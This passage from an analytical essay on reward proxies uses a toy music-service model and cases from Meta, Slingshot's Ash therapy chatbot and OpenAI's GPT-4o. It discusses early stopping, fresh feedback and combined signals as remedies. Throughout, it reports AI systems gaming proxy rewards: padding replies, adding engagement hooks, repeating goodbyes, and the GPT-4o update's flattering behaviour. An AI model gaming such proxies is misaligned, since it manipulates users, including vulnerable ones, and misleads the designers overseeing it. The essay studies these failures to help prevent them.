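The last objective in the table is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The agent may do only what every version of the person would consider at least as good as doing nothing, and among those options it chooses one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. This protects Bob, but it also rules out teaching a listener to follow a fugue if she would now slightly prefer not to learn, even if she would later be delighted that she had. That much caution might be right for someone with dementia, but it defeats the purpose of teaching a music student.

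A cleverer formula probably wouldn't help. Carroll and colleagues point out that if we change the story about Bob but keep the numbers, the same influence can look welcome. Months of dull songs that leave a listener grateful for a mediocre one could produce the same scores as the lessons on fugues, low at first and high later. Any objective based on the scores alone has to treat the two alike. To allow the lessons and forbid the dull months, the designer has to decide which ways of changing people are acceptable. She would still face this decision with better measurements of satisfaction, since they assume throughout that the agent knows every R_θ exactly.

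### Stopping early

Proxies can still be worth using, since the alternative is often no feedback at all. Even an imperfect proxy can do a lot of good if the agent doesn't fully maximise it.

If the proxy is q + h, a service that starts with q = 0.5 and no hooks has a proxy score of 0.5 and a listener satisfaction of 1.5. The quickest way to raise the score is to add quality and hooks equally. By the time the service runs out of spare effort, the score has risen to 1.32, which is 90% of the possible increase, and satisfaction has risen to 2.32. The agent can still raise the score to its maximum of 1.41, but only by giving up quality for hooks, which reduces satisfaction to 1.41, lower than at the start.

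How much stopping early helps depends on the proxy. If the same service optimises listening time, satisfaction stays at 1.5 until the spare effort runs out and then drops to 0, so stopping early prevents the drop but never raises satisfaction.

Meta's chatbot gives some evidence of the same pattern. Compared with the version that put a higher weight on hearts, the lower-weight version had about a third of the increase in hearts and a quarter of the loss in helpfulness, and it didn't get stuck saying goodbye. Meta's team could see the helpfulness scores, but a designer with only a proxy can't see where satisfaction peaks. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes considers halting all learning at a fixed time too crude and suggests blocking particular kinds of updates in particular situations, but doesn't claim to know which.

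The result also depends on how the agent optimises the reward. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods that Slingshot AI tried with the same reward for Ash, its mental-health chatbot. Picking the best of several ordinary replies, which limits how strange a reply can be, worked well in simulated conversations. So did most methods of training the model to imitate those picks while staying near its earlier behaviour. When the model could search freely for replies with a high reward, its average reply grew from 116 words to 253, mostly through padding, and simulated users disengaged more.

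### Fresh feedback

A proxy that stops working can be replaced if someone notices. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta improved the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team collected new conversations, retrained its reward models on them, and then changed the chatbot only slightly, so that its behaviour stayed close to what the reward models had been trained on. The main reward came from the preferences of trained annotators. The team also tried to predict users' reactions, but found the data noisy. It used only two predictions, whether users would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and only to select training examples.

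Seven of the eight models released between July 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement in week-long tests on real users. The best raised one measure, depth of engagement, by 19.4%. This is good evidence that frequent retraining can keep a proxy in line with its target over many rounds. But the target was engagement, which Milli and colleagues found to conflict with what Twitter users said they wanted from political posts. The music service would still have kept adding hooks if it had been retrained on fresh data about the wrong quantity.

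### Several signals together

Two flawed measures can sometimes correct each other. Suppose the music service also asks people the next morning whether they are glad they listened, and the answers follow q − h. Neither this measure nor listening time equals satisfaction, but

0.5 × (q + 3h) + 2.5 × (q − h) = 3q − h

so the right combination is satisfaction exactly. The weights are important. If the designer just adds the two measures together, the agent ends up with a satisfaction of 1.41 instead of 3.16. To find the right weights, she has to know how quality and hooks affect satisfaction, at least from a few careful experiments. And if the agent discovers a third kind of action that neither measure registers, no weights will help.

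Zhu and colleagues tested combinations of this kind for Ash. They trained a model to predict 39 features of users' later behaviour, such as gaining an insight, complaining or coming back within some number of days. Then they used different sets of these predictions to choose replies in 1,500 simulated conversations. When they rewarded longer messages from users, signs of distress rose by 2.4 percentage points, and users brooded. When they rewarded agreement, distress appeared to fall, but messages also became shorter, so users were probably just revealing less. Rewarding insight and other signs of progress in therapy produced more insight, but also more negative emotion. A combination of 26 signals raised positive emotion and the predicted chance that users would return, with no significant effect on distress.

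A model trained on this combination increased long-term return rates among real users, and signs of therapeutic progress rose too. That is encouraging, because a chatbot that had only learned to please people might have brought them back without the progress.

Human judgment can be one of the signals. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) shows that a firm with better objective measures should sometimes rely more on a manager's opinion. A bonus based on opinion works only if workers trust the firm to pay it, and better measures can make the relationship valuable enough that the firm won't break its word. The argument doesn't carry over directly to a program, which doesn't need to trust a promise of payment, but it is still useful to combine human judgment with objective measures. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with the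 GPT-4o update when every number looked fine.

Even the 26 signals don't show whether people are getting better. Slingshot treats coming back as a stand-in for improvement, partly because people who used Ash more also tended to show greater improvement in depression. That is a correlation from past use, like the one between listening time and satisfaction before anyone tried hooks. The company considers depression questionnaires too burdensome to give to everyone, and people who drop out would bias the results. But Slingshot could test whether the new model helps people or only brings them back by giving the questionnaires to a random sample of users of both the old and new models, and following up with those who stopped using Ash.
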